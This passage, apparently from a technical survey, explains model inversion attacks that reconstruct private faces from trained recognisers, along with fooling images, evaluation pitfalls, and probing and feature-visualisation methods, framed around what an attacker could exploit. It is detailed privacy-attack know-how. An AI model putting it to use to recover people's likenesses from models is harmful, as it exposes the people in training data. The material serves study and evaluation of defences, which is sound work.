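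None of the public faces belonged to the 1,000 celebrities, yet attack accuracy rose from 0% to 28%, 44% and 46% on the three recognisers. As a control, the researchers generated faces from public data alone. These looked realistic but never matched the intended person, so the identity in the successful reconstructions came from the target model.

The order of the three results reverses the 2015 finding, in which the least accurate recogniser yielded the clearest faces. Attacks that used a generator recovered more from the more powerful networks. The earlier order reflected the weakness of pixel search, which failed on complex models regardless of what they had learned.

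Attackers need fairly little public data, but it has to be the right kind. In one test, reducing the public set from 1,000 people to 100 lowered attack accuracy by at most seven points, while replacing the set with a different collection, in which more people wore sunglasses, lowered it by more than 20. Zhang and colleagues recovered part of the loss by straightening and cropping the faces.

### From custom-made to ready-made generators

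In *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks*, Chen, Kahla and colleagues (2020) made more use of the target in training the generator. They ran every public image through the target and recorded its confidence scores. They then trained the discriminator to predict these scores as well as spot fakes, which pushed the generator towards features that the target uses. They also searched for a distribution of z, with a mean and a spread, so that one search yields many images of a person.

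Against the strongest of the three recognisers, attack accuracy rose from 31% to 81%. The 31% comes from Chen and colleagues' rerun of the earlier attack, averaged over five attempts. Zhang and colleagues had reported 46%, keeping the best of five. On another recogniser, the earlier attack reached 21%. Using the target's labels alone raised this to 35%, and using the distribution alone raised it to 47%. Both changes together, with a further term that favours images the target classifies confidently, raised it to 72%.

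An experiment with handwritten digits shows the benefit of the labels. The target was trained only on the digits 0 to 4, and the public images contained only 5 to 9. When targeting a 0, the older attack tended to produce a 6. The target classified it as a 0 because it had no class for 6, but the evaluation classifier, trained on all ten digits, did not. The new attack produced a recognisable 0 from the same public images. A generator can evidently combine strokes from its training images into a shape absent from those images, provided the target's scores influence its training.

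These earlier methods required a new generator for every target and public images that closely resembled the private ones. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) removed both requirements in *Plug & Play Attacks*. They used StyleGAN2, a publicly available generator already trained on faces, without adjusting it for the target. Their search adjusts w, an intermediate code that StyleGAN2 computes from z. Traits such as hair and face shape are easier to change separately in w than in z.

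They also replaced the usual loss, −log y, where y is the target's confidence. Its push on the class logit has strength 1 − y, so at 99% confidence only a hundredth of it remains, and the search stalls on whatever face it happens to have reached. The replacement is a distance from hyperbolic geometry:

d(u, v) = arcosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)))

where u contains the target's logits, scaled so that their absolute values add up to 1, and v has 0.9999 for the intended class and 0 elsewhere. As the vectors approach length 1, the denominator approaches zero and small differences still count heavily. The search also crops each image randomly before the target sees it. It begins with the 200 most promising of 2,000 random faces and finally keeps the 50 whose scores hold up best over 100 further random transformations.

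In one test the full attack reached 94%, compared with 76% with the usual loss and 80% without the final selection. That selection matters because several quite different faces could all score near 100%, and transforming the images exposed the false successes.

Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at GAN Priors*, then extended the search to activations inside the generator. StyleGAN2 builds an image in blocks, with the early ones setting pose and face shape and the later ones setting details. Their method, IF-GMI, first searches over w and then adjusts the activations passed between blocks, keeping them within a fixed distance of their starting values. This lets the attack produce faces that the generator could not produce through w alone. Adjusting too many blocks fits the image to quirks of the target and makes it less realistic. The distance limit made almost no difference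 to accuracy in Qiu and colleagues' own test (94.7% with it and 94.5% without), although they present it as necessary.

The four attacks were compared on one face recogniser, first with a generator trained on photographs and then with one trained on faces from artworks in the Metropolitan Museum.

| Attack | Generator | What the search adjusts | Accuracy, photographs | Accuracy, artworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
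| Zhang and colleagues | Trained on public images | z | 13.1% | 3.8% |
| Chen and colleagues | Trained on public images with the target's scores | Mean and spread of z | 12.7% | 0.3% |
| Struppek and colleagues | Ready-made | w | 96.2% | 62.8% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Ready-made | w, then activations between blocks | 97.9% | 94.9% |

The first two attacks do far worse here than in the papers that introduced them, where the public and private images came from the same collection and had the same tight cropping. The public photographs used here show whole heads and backgrounds. Struppek and colleagues had found the same weakness, with somewhat different scores. In a similar test, their own attack reached 88.5% and the knowledge-enriched one reached 5.7%.

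Both newer attacks remain standard. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) uses them to test its target models, with a face generator trained on none of the targeted people. The basic objective has also lasted. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) writes it as one term for the target's confidence plus one for realism. The generator is easier to replace, and *Turning Black Box into White Box* (2026) uses a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise in stages. A diffusion model normally predicts the noise, so the attack adds a second network that predicts the clean image and can therefore be steered.

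### Inversion without gradients

All four attacks in the table assume white-box access. In 2022 Struppek and colleagues still called it an open question whether inversion could give meaningful results without gradients. Zhang and colleagues had already mentioned one approach that needs only queries, which is to train a decoder network to run the target in reverse. The attacker submits public images, records the confidence scores and trains the decoder to recover each image from its scores.

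Later work extended inversion through a generator to the same setting. *Prediction Exposes Your Face* (2024) uses only the target's predictions. For targets that return only class labels, *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (2023) transfers the target's knowledge to another model, much as extraction attacks do. The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) concludes that reconstruction quality still depends on how much the target's interface exposes and on the strength of the generative prior, meaning the generator's built-in bias toward realistic images.

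### Separating the target from the generator

A convincing portrait thus combines information from the target with detail from the generator. Zhang and colleagues' control shows that identity comes from the target, but much of the rest cannot. Struppek and colleagues attacked recognisers trained on small, tightly cropped faces, yet the reconstructions measured 1,024 pixels on a side and included clothing and scenery. The generator supplied the clothing and scenery, along with the finest detail of skin and hair. *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (2026) similarly notes that inversion often fails to recover fine detail from networks that generalise well.

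It is harder to tell whether a facial trait comes from the classifier or the generator. As Struppek and colleagues explain, a classifier has to learn only enough to distinguish a person from the others in its training data. If glasses and a beard suffice, it may never learn the shape of the nose, but the generator will still produce a nose. An attacker could repeat the search from other starting points and with other generators, and trust the traits that recur. But a trait missing from every generator's training data would still be missing from the results, even if the target responded strongly to it.

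The generator also removes information. According to *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, each step effectively splits the target's gradient into two parts. The search follows the part that corresponds to changes the generator can draw, such as a wider jaw. The generator filters out the rest, which corresponds to changes that no realistic face would show. This second part is noise when recovering a face, but the target does respond to those changes, and a faint adversarial perturbation can exploit them.

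The best method for an attacker therefore depends on the plan. A generator helps when images should resemble real ones, whether for training a surrogate or for showing a face to a camera. Feature inversion is better for choosing a layer to disturb, since it shows roughly which properties each layer still carries. For a perturbation that people won't notice, a generator's image may be the least informative result, because a generator-based search discards the unnatural patterns that plain pixel search leaves in.

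## When a reconstruction is itself an adversarial input

A generator restricts inversion to realistic faces, but the search doesn't check whether the face belongs to the right person. The attacker usually doesn't know what the target looks like, so the only evidence of identity is the model's score. Adversarial inputs also raise this score, without depicting the person the model predicts. A reconstruction can therefore be a likeness of the target, an adversarial input or a mixture of the two.

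### Comparing the objectives

In a common notation, the two searches are

perturbation: maximise log Fₜ(x) subject to ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε

inversion: maximise log Fₜ(x) − λR(x)

Fₜ(x) is the model's confidence in the target class, x₀ is a real picture, R(x) measures how unrealistic x is, and λ sets how much realism counts. A perturbation has to stay close to one real picture, while a reconstruction has to look like real pictures in general.

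Without the demand for closeness to x₀ or the demand for realism, both searches look for whichever image scores highest. An L-infinity budget of ε = 1 allows every possible image, so x₀ is only a starting point. Setting λ = 0 removes realism from the objective.

The four-pixel classifier from the first section shows how limits on the search affect confidence. The starting picture has 0.6 in both left pixels and 0.4 in both right ones, and the target class is "right". If each pixel can change by at most ε = 0.15, the best picture has 0.45 on the left and 0.55 on the right, and scores 73%. If real pictures only contain values between 0.3 and 0.7, the best realistic picture has 0.3 on the left and 0.7 on the right, and scores 98%. Without either limit, the search ends at 0 and 1 with 99.995%, so the picture with the highest confidence is unlike any real one. A person would still agree that its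 right column is brighter, but people often disagree with the class a deep network assigns to such a picture.

### Fooling images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images with almost no requirement that they look realistic, although they had hoped for recognisable pictures. Their program kept the best image so far for each class, randomly altered one of these images, and used the result to replace the best image of any class in which it scored higher. This search requires confidence scores but no gradients.

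In one version, the program started from noise and altered pixels independently. In the other, a small network computed each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition. Visitors to a website had already used this second method to breed pictures that both people and AlexNet recognised, so the method could produce recognisable images.

| Classifier | Images | Generations | Median confidence |
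|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (handwritten digits) | Independent pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (handwritten digits) | Regular patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | Independent pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | Regular patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |

Almost none of these images looked like their class to a person who didn't know the label. For comparison, AlexNet's median confidence on real photographs it classified correctly was 86.7%. Even the independent-pixel images, which look like television static, reached 99% confidence in 45 of the 1,000 classes.

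The regular patterns contained pieces of their classes. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and many images of a "1" had vertical bars. Many images repeated one element, and removing the extra copies often lowered the confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the networks respond more to local features that distinguish a class than to an object's overall structure. Their main hypothesis is that a classifier divides all possible images among its classes without estimating whether an image is likely to occur. If so, it can assign high confidence to large regions of image space far from any real photograph.

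Several networks share some of these features. The researchers trained two networks of AlexNet's design from different random starting weights. Both gave the same label to 64% of the fooling images, though both were at least 99% confident for only 6%. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which differ in design, gave the same label to about a fifth of the images.

Retraining with fooling images as an extra class worked on only one classifier. The photograph classifier's median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the digit classifier's was still 99.15% after 15 rounds. The retrained photograph classifier also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the website into the extra class. It had evidently learned the style of the image-making method, so fooling images made in another way may still work against it.

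The researchers also ran a gradient search. Without a penalty, it reached 99.99% confidence, but most of the images were unrecognisable. Penalising extreme pixel values made the images more recognisable and lowered the average confidence to 98.6%. With stronger blurring, many classes never reached 99%. An attacker who selects images by confidence alone will therefore tend to choose the less recognisable ones.

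### Realistic faces of the wrong person

A generator restricts the search much more, but the attacker can accidentally loosen the restriction. StyleGAN normally sends a single code w to all its blocks. In *MIRROR*, An, Tao and colleagues (2022) tried giving each block its own code, and the search easily reached very low loss with unnatural images. Photo-editing tools use the same enlarged space successfully, but they fit the codes to a reference photograph, while inversion has only the classifier's score. The researchers therefore returned to a single code and kept it within the range that typical faces produce.

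This made the faces look natural, but some still showed the wrong person. For one person, every face had the wrong gender, but the model still identified them all as that person. An and colleagues suspect that the model relied too heavily on a few low-level features. They also reran Zhang and colleagues' generator attack on six face recognisers. The targeted recognisers accepted 88% to 100% of the faces, but other models trained on the same people accepted only 5% to 45%.

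Rising confidence during a search doesn't show that the likeness is improving. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* found that, even as confidence rose, the target model's gradient matched realistic changes only slightly better than a random direction would.

Researchers usually guard against such errors with a separate evaluation classifier, the basis of attack accuracy. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, found that this classifier often makes the same mistake as the target. They compare these false positives to a less familiar kind of adversarial example. In the usual kind, which they call Type II, a small change alters the model's answer but not a person's. In Type I, a large change alters a person's answer but not the model's:

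T(x′) = T(x) and h(x′) ≠ h(x)

Here T is the target model, x is a real photograph of the target person, x′ is the reconstruction and h is an ideal judge. A reconstruction that the model accepts but that shows someone else fits this definition. An ordinary photograph of a stranger whom the model mistakes for the target person also fits, so meeting the definition doesn't by itself show that the search created anything adversarial.

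Ho and colleagues therefore tested whether false reconstructions also transfer between models, as adversarial inputs often do. They attacked a face classifier with the method of Struppek and colleagues, collected the reconstructions that did not show the target, and gave them to a second classifier trained on the same people. It assigned 89.04% of them to the target. As a control, they paired each photograph of a stranger with one of those people at random. The second classifier assigned 0.94% of these photographs to the paired person.

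The gap shows that the search produces features both classifiers respond to, but some of these could be the person's real traits. A reconstruction with the person's nose and someone else's jaw may be a poor likeness and still give a classifier real evidence of identity. The randomly paired strangers were not selected for any such resemblance. A stricter control would use strangers whom the target model already mistakes for the person.

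An and colleagues used photographs of this kind in a small study. Nine participants saw a reconstruction and chose the matching person from five photographs. They were right 96% of the time when the other four photographs showed random people, and 79% when they showed people the model had misclassified as the target. Guessing would have given 20%. At least some reconstructions therefore contain more of a person's identity than the model needs to accept a face.

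### How many reconstructions are false

To measure the problem more widely, Ho and colleagues had Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose image and text model, compare each reconstruction with four real photographs of the target. The table gives some of their results for attacks described in the previous section. The last two columns show how often the evaluation classifier accepted the reconstructions that Gemini rejected and the ones that Gemini accepted.

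| Attack | Generator's training images | Classifier accepts | Gemini accepts | Classifier accepts, if Gemini rejects | Classifier accepts, if Gemini accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struppek and colleagues | Photographs | 91.4% | 28.4% | 90.1% | 94.6% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Photographs | 95.9% | 34.5% | 94.6% | 98.2% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Artworks | 72.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% | 90.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | Photographs | 73.1% | 69.5% | 69.8% | 74.6% |

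The fifth column is the false-positive rate, which is the share of the reconstructions rejected by Gemini that the classifier accepts. It ranged from 41% to 99% across the 23 set-ups without a defence. Of 1,000 reconstructions in the first row, Gemini accepts about 284 and rejects 716. The classifier accepts roughly 269 of the 284 and 645 of the 716, so its false-positive rate is about 90%, while about 71% of the images it accepts are false by Gemini's judgement. Because the classifier accepts nearly the same share of both groups, its verdict is very weak evidence of likeness.

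Gemini recognized the right person in fewer than one in 60 of the artwork-based reconstructions, although in the previous section the attack of Qiu and colleagues seemed to work almost as well with a generator trained on paintings as with one trained on photographs. Gemini may have rejected some of the reconstructions because of their painted style, since it was comparing them with photographs.

All these rates depend on Gemini's judgement, so the researchers also asked people. Four participants judged each of 300 reconstructions, and the researchers used the 215 on which at least three agreed as the standard. By that standard, the evaluation classifier's false-positive rate was 43.7% and Gemini's was 15.1%. Another table in the paper lists Gemini's rate as 22.9%, with no explanation for the difference. Gemini accepted 95% of the reconstructions that people accepted, so it was not too strict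 on the clear cases. But the classifier's 43.7% is near the bottom of the range measured with Gemini. The sample covered only ten set-ups and left out the images on which people disagreed, so the overall extent of the problem is uncertain.

The two classifiers may agree because they learned the same features. Non-robust features predict the class, but changes to the image that people don't notice can reverse them. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) found that several defences against inversion work by making models rely on non-robust features. A second classifier could assign a reconstruction that contains mainly such features to the target class, even if the image doesn't look like anyone in particular.

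### Adversarial examples that improve inversion

Inversion can also fail in the opposite way, producing an image that people recognise but classifiers don't. This often happens with decoders, the networks that turn a model's outputs back into images. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial Examples*, attribute this to the usual training objective, the squared difference between pixels. Large areas of colour dominate this difference, so the decoder can miss small details that determine the class.

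Their attacker has only query access to the target and a set of public images of other people. The attacker trains a surrogate on the target's answers and then trains the decoder to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × CE(S(x̂), y)

where x̂ is the reconstruction of image x, S is the surrogate, y is the target's list of confidence scores for x, and CE (cross-entropy) is large when the surrogate's scores for the reconstruction differ from y. The second term penalises reconstructions that look right but have lost the details that matter to the classifier.

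The attacker also adds adversarial examples to the decoder's training images. To make them, the attacker alters each public image through repeated queries until none of its original top few classes is still among the top few. This criterion is used because the people in the public images don't belong to any of the target's classes, so there is no correct label to change. The decoder then trains on pairs of nearly identical images with very different scores. To reproduce both, it has to learn which small details change the target's output.

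| Decoder training | Attack accuracy, faces | Attack accuracy, digits |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel difference only | 12.4% | 72.5% |
| With the surrogate's verdict | 20.4% | 90.4% |
| With adversarial examples as well | 31.7% | 94.1% |

In a further test on faces, Zhou and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often adversarial examples fooled the target and how accurate the attack was. Examples that fooled the target 81.7% of the time gave an attack accuracy of 34.9%. Examples with larger changes fooled it 96.6% of the time, but accuracy fell to 19.9%.

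These gains were measured by classifiers, and the pixel error on faces rose from 0.203 to 0.240 as accuracy improved. The decoder may partly have learned to add patterns that classifiers respond to. The digits offer some evidence of real improvement, because a 3 that the older decoder had made look much like an 8 became recognisable as a 3.

### Telling a likeness from a false positive

A false reconstruction misleads an attacker who wants to know what a person or class looks like, for example to choose a lookalike or prepare a disguise. It may still work as an adversarial input, because the target model accepts it. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a web page whose background pattern makes an image search engine misclassify the page's topic without visitors noticing.

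*LBFTI* (2026), which reconstructs faces from stored embeddings, sets three requirements that separate these cases. The target system must accept the reconstructed face, a model not used in the reconstruction must also accept it, and people must recognise the person.

| Target model | Independent model | People | What the attacker has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Rejects | See someone else | An input for this model only |
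| Accepts | Accepts | See someone else | An input that may transfer, but a false portrait |
| Accepts | Accepts | Recognise the person | A portrait that also works as an input |
| Rejects | Rejects | Recognise the person | A portrait that fails as an input |

*From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) uses only the second requirement and counts a reconstruction as successful if a different face encoder accepts it. This tests transfer well but likeness less well, since models can share errors. Evaluators with different training help expose such errors, and their results can differ widely. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, a standard evaluator accepted 43% of one model's reconstructions, while one hardened against adversarial inputs accepted 90% of the same images. The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* likewise advises combining several measures because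 no single one is enough.

Real attackers can rarely run all these checks. Gemini and the human participants compared reconstructions with photographs of the target, and an attacker who already has such photographs has less need for inversion. Without them, an attacker can reject a distorted face but can't tell when a realistic face belongs to someone else.

An and colleagues offer a partial substitute that requires only the target model's scores. They noticed that false reconstructions of a person had more varied runner-up classes than correct ones, even when the model was equally confident in both. Their program therefore makes several reconstructions, finds the largest group whose images share at least two of their top five classes, and keeps the most confident image in that group. The method assumes that errors differ from run to run, so it would miss an error that the model's bias produces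 every time.

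## Probing a network's internal features

Inversion produces an image, and the attacker then has to work out which features of the image the model responded to. Probing starts with a named property, such as "wears glasses", and tests whether a layer's activations encode it. The probe yields a direction in the layer's activation space, but this direction can help the attacker only if the network uses it, and the probe alone can't establish that.

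### Training a linear probe

The standard method comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. It has four steps:

1. Run labelled images through the network without changing its parameters, and record a layer's activations h for each image.
2. Train a linear classifier, softmax(Wh + b), to predict the labels from the activations alone.
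3. Measure its accuracy on held-out images, which played no part in the training.
4. Read the weights as a direction. For "glasses" against "no glasses", subtracting one row of W from the other gives the vector along which the probe's preference for "glasses" rises fastest.

Alain and Bengio trained a separate linear probe on the output of each of the 16 blocks in ResNet-50, a photograph classifier with 1,000 classes, to predict the class. A probe on the raw image was wrong 99% of the time. The error fell to 94% after the first block, 77% after the eighth and 31% after the last. Later layers rearrange information about the picture into a form that a linear classifier can use. They can't add information, since they only process what earlier layers pass on.

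Some of the drop in probe error across layers happens even without training. On handwritten digits, the error fell from 8% to 2% after the images had passed through layers whose parameters were still random. An accurate probe therefore doesn't prove that the network learned the property.

### Readable but unused

In the four-pixel classifier from the first section, a probe can easily read a property that has no effect on the classifier's confidence. The first layer outputs the brightness of each column, which is (1.2, 0.8) for the original picture. These two activations add up to the total brightness, so a probe trained to tell whether a picture is bright overall can always be right by weighting them equally. Its direction is then (1, 1). But the classifier's confidence depends only on the difference between the columns. Moving the activations along the probe's direction to (1.3, 0.9) leaves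 the confidence in "left" at 88%, while an equally long move to (1.1, 0.9) lowers it to 73%.

A probe can also succeed by memorising. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this effect using labels that have no meaning. They probed ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector, for the word's part of speech. For the control task, they randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn this task only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Their measure, selectivity, is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

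| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by more than 20 on the random one, so the probe's accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suspect the first layer's accuracy is higher because it makes individual words easier to recognise.

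*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but the control task always gives it the same label. Researchers still use selectivity, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats a high score as a sign that a representation really encodes the property. A comparable control for face recognition would randomly label each person as wearing glasses or not, and use that label for all of the person's photographs. A probe that learned those labels well could be recognising people, and its direction might have little to do with glasses.

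The brightness probe would pass such a test, because a probe with two weights can memorise almost nothing. But selectivity doesn't measure whether the network uses the information the probe extracts. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared language models trained on tasks that required a property, such as the tense of a verb, with models trained on tasks that did not. Probes for the property scored about the same on both.

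### Checking by intervention

To test whether a network uses a property, researchers change the activations and see how the output changes. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes the property from the activations. If the network relied on the property, its performance should fall. Because removing any information can hurt performance, the method has two further conditions. Performance should fall further than it does after removing the same amount of random information, and putting the property back should largely restore performance. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) restates both conditions.

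Another approach, activation patching, copies activations from one input's run into another's. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used it on a vision transformer they had trained to count black shapes. The network keeps one vector for each image patch and one summary vector, which it uses to produce its answer. They paired each picture with a copy that had fewer shapes and swapped single vectors between the two runs, layer by layer.

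Huang and Chang found that in the final layers, a probe could predict the total number of shapes from any one shape's patch with over 90% accuracy, yet swapping that patch left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, probes predicted the number poorly from the same patches, but copying a shape's patch from a two-shape picture into the same position in a one-shape picture changed the answer from 1 to 2. Their tentative explanation is that the summary vector has finished collecting information from the patches before the last layers. An attacker who picked the layer with the most accurate probe would have disturbed patches that no longer affected the answer. The experiment covered 20 picture pairs and one model, so other networks may stop using their patches at a different depth.

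Even when a network does use a property, the probe's weight vector can point the wrong way. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain why for probes that predict a number. If the activations are described by the independent directions in which they vary, the probe gives each direction the weight

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance between the activation along that direction and the property, σ² is the variance along the direction and n is the number of examples. λ sets a penalty on large weights, and many probes leave it at zero.

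Suppose the network uses a direction that has a variance of 100 and a covariance of 5 with the property. A second direction has a variance of only 0.0001 and, by chance, a covariance of 0.001 with the property. Without a penalty, the probe's weights on the two directions are 0.05 and 10, so its vector points almost entirely along the second, meaningless direction. With λ/n = 1, the weights become about 0.05 and 0.001, and the vector points mostly along the first direction.

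Emneby and colleagues tested this on the language model Llama-2-7B with 8,000 names of people born in the twentieth century. They took the activations for one person and replaced their component along the probe's direction with that of someone born in another decade. If the model uses that direction, its prediction should move towards the second person's decade. They also fitted a direction by directly optimising the effect of the swap.

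| Direction | Error in reading the birth year | Error after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Probe without penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Probe with penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Fitted to the effect of the swap | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The probe that read the year best had no effect, since its error after the swap was 13.7, the same as without a swap. Its reading error was measured on the same names used to fit it, so it looks more accurate than it would on new names. But in a small transformer for which the researchers could list every possible input, the unpenalised probe also failed to steer the output, so sampling noise can't be the whole explanation. The researchers recommend choosing the penalty by how well the direction works in an intervention. An attacker with white-box access can run the same check by moving activations along the direction and watching the target's scores.

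A property that has little influence on a model in ordinary use may still be useful to an attacker. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026) studied a model that answers questions about pictures. A probe decoded vertical position from the model's activations with 94% accuracy, but the model chose correctly between the two vertical options only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a direction representing vertical position to the activations still shifted the answers. The best direction for steering differed from the one the best probe found.

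### Visualising what a unit responds to

Probes can only test properties that someone has thought to label, but feature visualisation needs no labels. The researcher picks a unit, starts from random noise and follows the gradient to an image that activates the unit as strongly as possible. This is the same search as class inversion, with a unit's activation in place of a class's confidence, and it can also produce unnatural images. A person then looks at the image and describes it.

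*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) describes networks built so that a unit's visualisation is unrelated to its behaviour on photographs. A small added classifier distinguishes photographs from visualisations with 99.5% accuracy, and its output determines which signal the altered unit receives. For a photograph, the unit receives the signal of a unit that detects feathers, and for a visualisation it receives the signal of one that detects doughnuts. Visualising the unit therefore produces a doughnut, although the unit ignores doughnuts in photographs. Applying this method to the whole last layer of Inception-V1, a photograph classifier, reduced its accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

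A variant needs no extra classifier, because visualisations activate units far more strongly than photographs do. The researchers added units that are inactive at ordinary activation levels and dominate at higher ones. All 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then produced nearly the same visualisation, and the network's accuracy did not change.

Geirhos and colleagues had in mind a company that hides a model's behaviour from an auditor. The owner of a published model could use the same trick to mislead attackers who study the model's features.

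Ordinary networks have a milder version of the problem. In an unaltered Inception-V1, the researchers compared the activations for a class's visualisation with those for photographs of the same class. The two sets of activations were about as dissimilar as those for photographs of unrelated classes through the first two thirds of the layers, and became more similar only in the last third. A visualisation can thus reach a high score through different intermediate activations from those that photographs produce.

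The paper also proves that, in general, no way of interpreting such images can solve this problem. The points where a function is highest and lowest do not determine its values elsewhere, even if the function is known to be a neural network. The earlier two-pixel classifier for "both bright or both dark" is a small example. Geirhos and colleagues recommend visualisations for exploring a network, but not for confirming a hypothesis about it.

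### Sparse autoencoders

A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, probably because networks encode more features than a layer has dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations e as a longer list z, in which most entries are meant to be zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

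z = σ(A(e − c) + b)

ê = Dz + c

Here σ is a non-linear function that helps keep z sparse, and training adjusts A, D and the offsets until ê is close to e. Each column of D is a direction in the original representation space, and the matching entry of z measures how strongly that feature is present. Training requires no labels, but the resulting features are unnamed.

Many features in image models are hard to name. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained 27 autoencoders on the activations of three image models. The autoencoders' reconstructions accounted for 89% to 99% of the variance in the activations. To test whether the features were interpretable, the researchers gave a language model captions of image regions, along with a feature's activations, and had it guess the common concept. The model then used that guess to predict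 the feature's activations on other images. The average correlation between predicted and real activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, depending on the autoencoder. The low correlations may be partly due to the captions, which leave out much of what a picture contains. Other common measures of interpretability mostly did not match this score or one another.

Features are usually named by looking at the images that activate them most, but this can confuse a feature with its context. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature whose top images suggested the label "bird perched on a branch". The researchers gave the model a blank image, added the feature's direction to its activations and had the attached language model describe the image. It described a dense tangle of thin branches with berries.

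For the image encoder of InternVL3, the researchers examined the 300 features for which descriptions based on top-activating images differed most from those based on steering. For 125 of these features, the image-based description named an animal while the steering-based one indicated the background. That number fell to 19 when the researchers covered the parts of each image that did not activate the feature. Steering-based descriptions did worse on most measures overall, but combining steering with the top-activating images gave the best results. In another model, Gemma 3, about 5,000 of 7,690 active features had a description that passed the researchers' quality filter.

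*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) shows a feature's effect by changing its strength and decoding the altered activations into an image. The images that most activated one feature showed birds with pale tails, so it could have encoded the tail's colour, its pose or flight. Strengthening the feature turned the tail white in the decoded image. In a test with bird photographs, a language model predicted which of two images would activate a feature more. It was right 73.0% of the time when given examples of high and low activation, and 74.8% when also given the decoded images.

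When Gu and colleagues changed a feature of individual image patches and measured it again in the decoded image, it had moved in the intended direction 64.4% of the time, compared with 87.0% for features of the whole image. An attacker who relies on changing one such feature should expect the change to fail fairly often.

Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used an autoencoder to split the direction of a language model's truthfulness probe into features. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on changed the model's output in up to 27% of cases. Removing an equal number that only the probe weighted heavily changed it in 6%, and removing random features changed it in 1%. Rankings of features by their weight in the probe and by the model's reliance on them overlapped by only about 12%, so most of the probe's strongest features would have been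 poor targets.

### Pasting objects into pictures

A description of a feature lets a researcher predict how the network will label an altered photograph. If a unit detects igloos and supports the label "clean room", pasting an igloo into a suitable picture should push the label towards "clean room". Mu and Andreas (2020) tested predictions of this kind in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*. They compare their attacks with the earlier image-patch attacks that Carter and colleagues found by searching among visualisations in *Activation Atlas* (2019). Mu and Andreas instead wanted written descriptions that a person could use directly.

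Their network was a ResNet-18 that names the type of scene in a photograph. For each of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer, they marked the image regions where the unit's activation was in its top 0.5%. They compared these regions with hand-drawn outlines of objects, parts, colours and scenes, and scored each candidate description by

overlap = area in both / area in either

A search then joined concepts with AND, OR and NOT to increase the overlap. One unit whose best single label was "bullring" responded to sports fields in general, except football fields. Allowing up to ten concepts raised the average overlap from 0.059 to 0.099, so even the long descriptions fit loosely. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, add that these descriptions explain a unit's behaviour only at its highest activations.

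These units feed directly into the final scores, so the weight between a unit and a class shows how much the unit supports that class. To plan an attack, Mu and Andreas looked for a heavily weighted unit whose description included something that didn't belong to the class. They then edited a photograph by hand and checked how the ResNet-18 and three other networks trained on the same scenes labeled it.

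| Edit | Change of label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paste an igloo into a corridor | Corridor to clean room | Reliable on the ResNet-18 if the igloo is large enough, but does not transfer to all the other networks |
| Turn the water blue | Swimming hole to grotto | Works on many of the networks |
| Paste an object into a street | Street to fire escape | Depends more on the object's size and position |

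The water attack was based on a unit that supports "swimming hole" and responds to water that isn't blue. Mu and Andreas suspect a bias in the shared training photographs because several networks made the same mistake. The igloo attack seems to exploit a quirk of one network. An accurate description of a unit in one model can therefore be useless for attacking another, which matters to an attacker who has only a surrogate.

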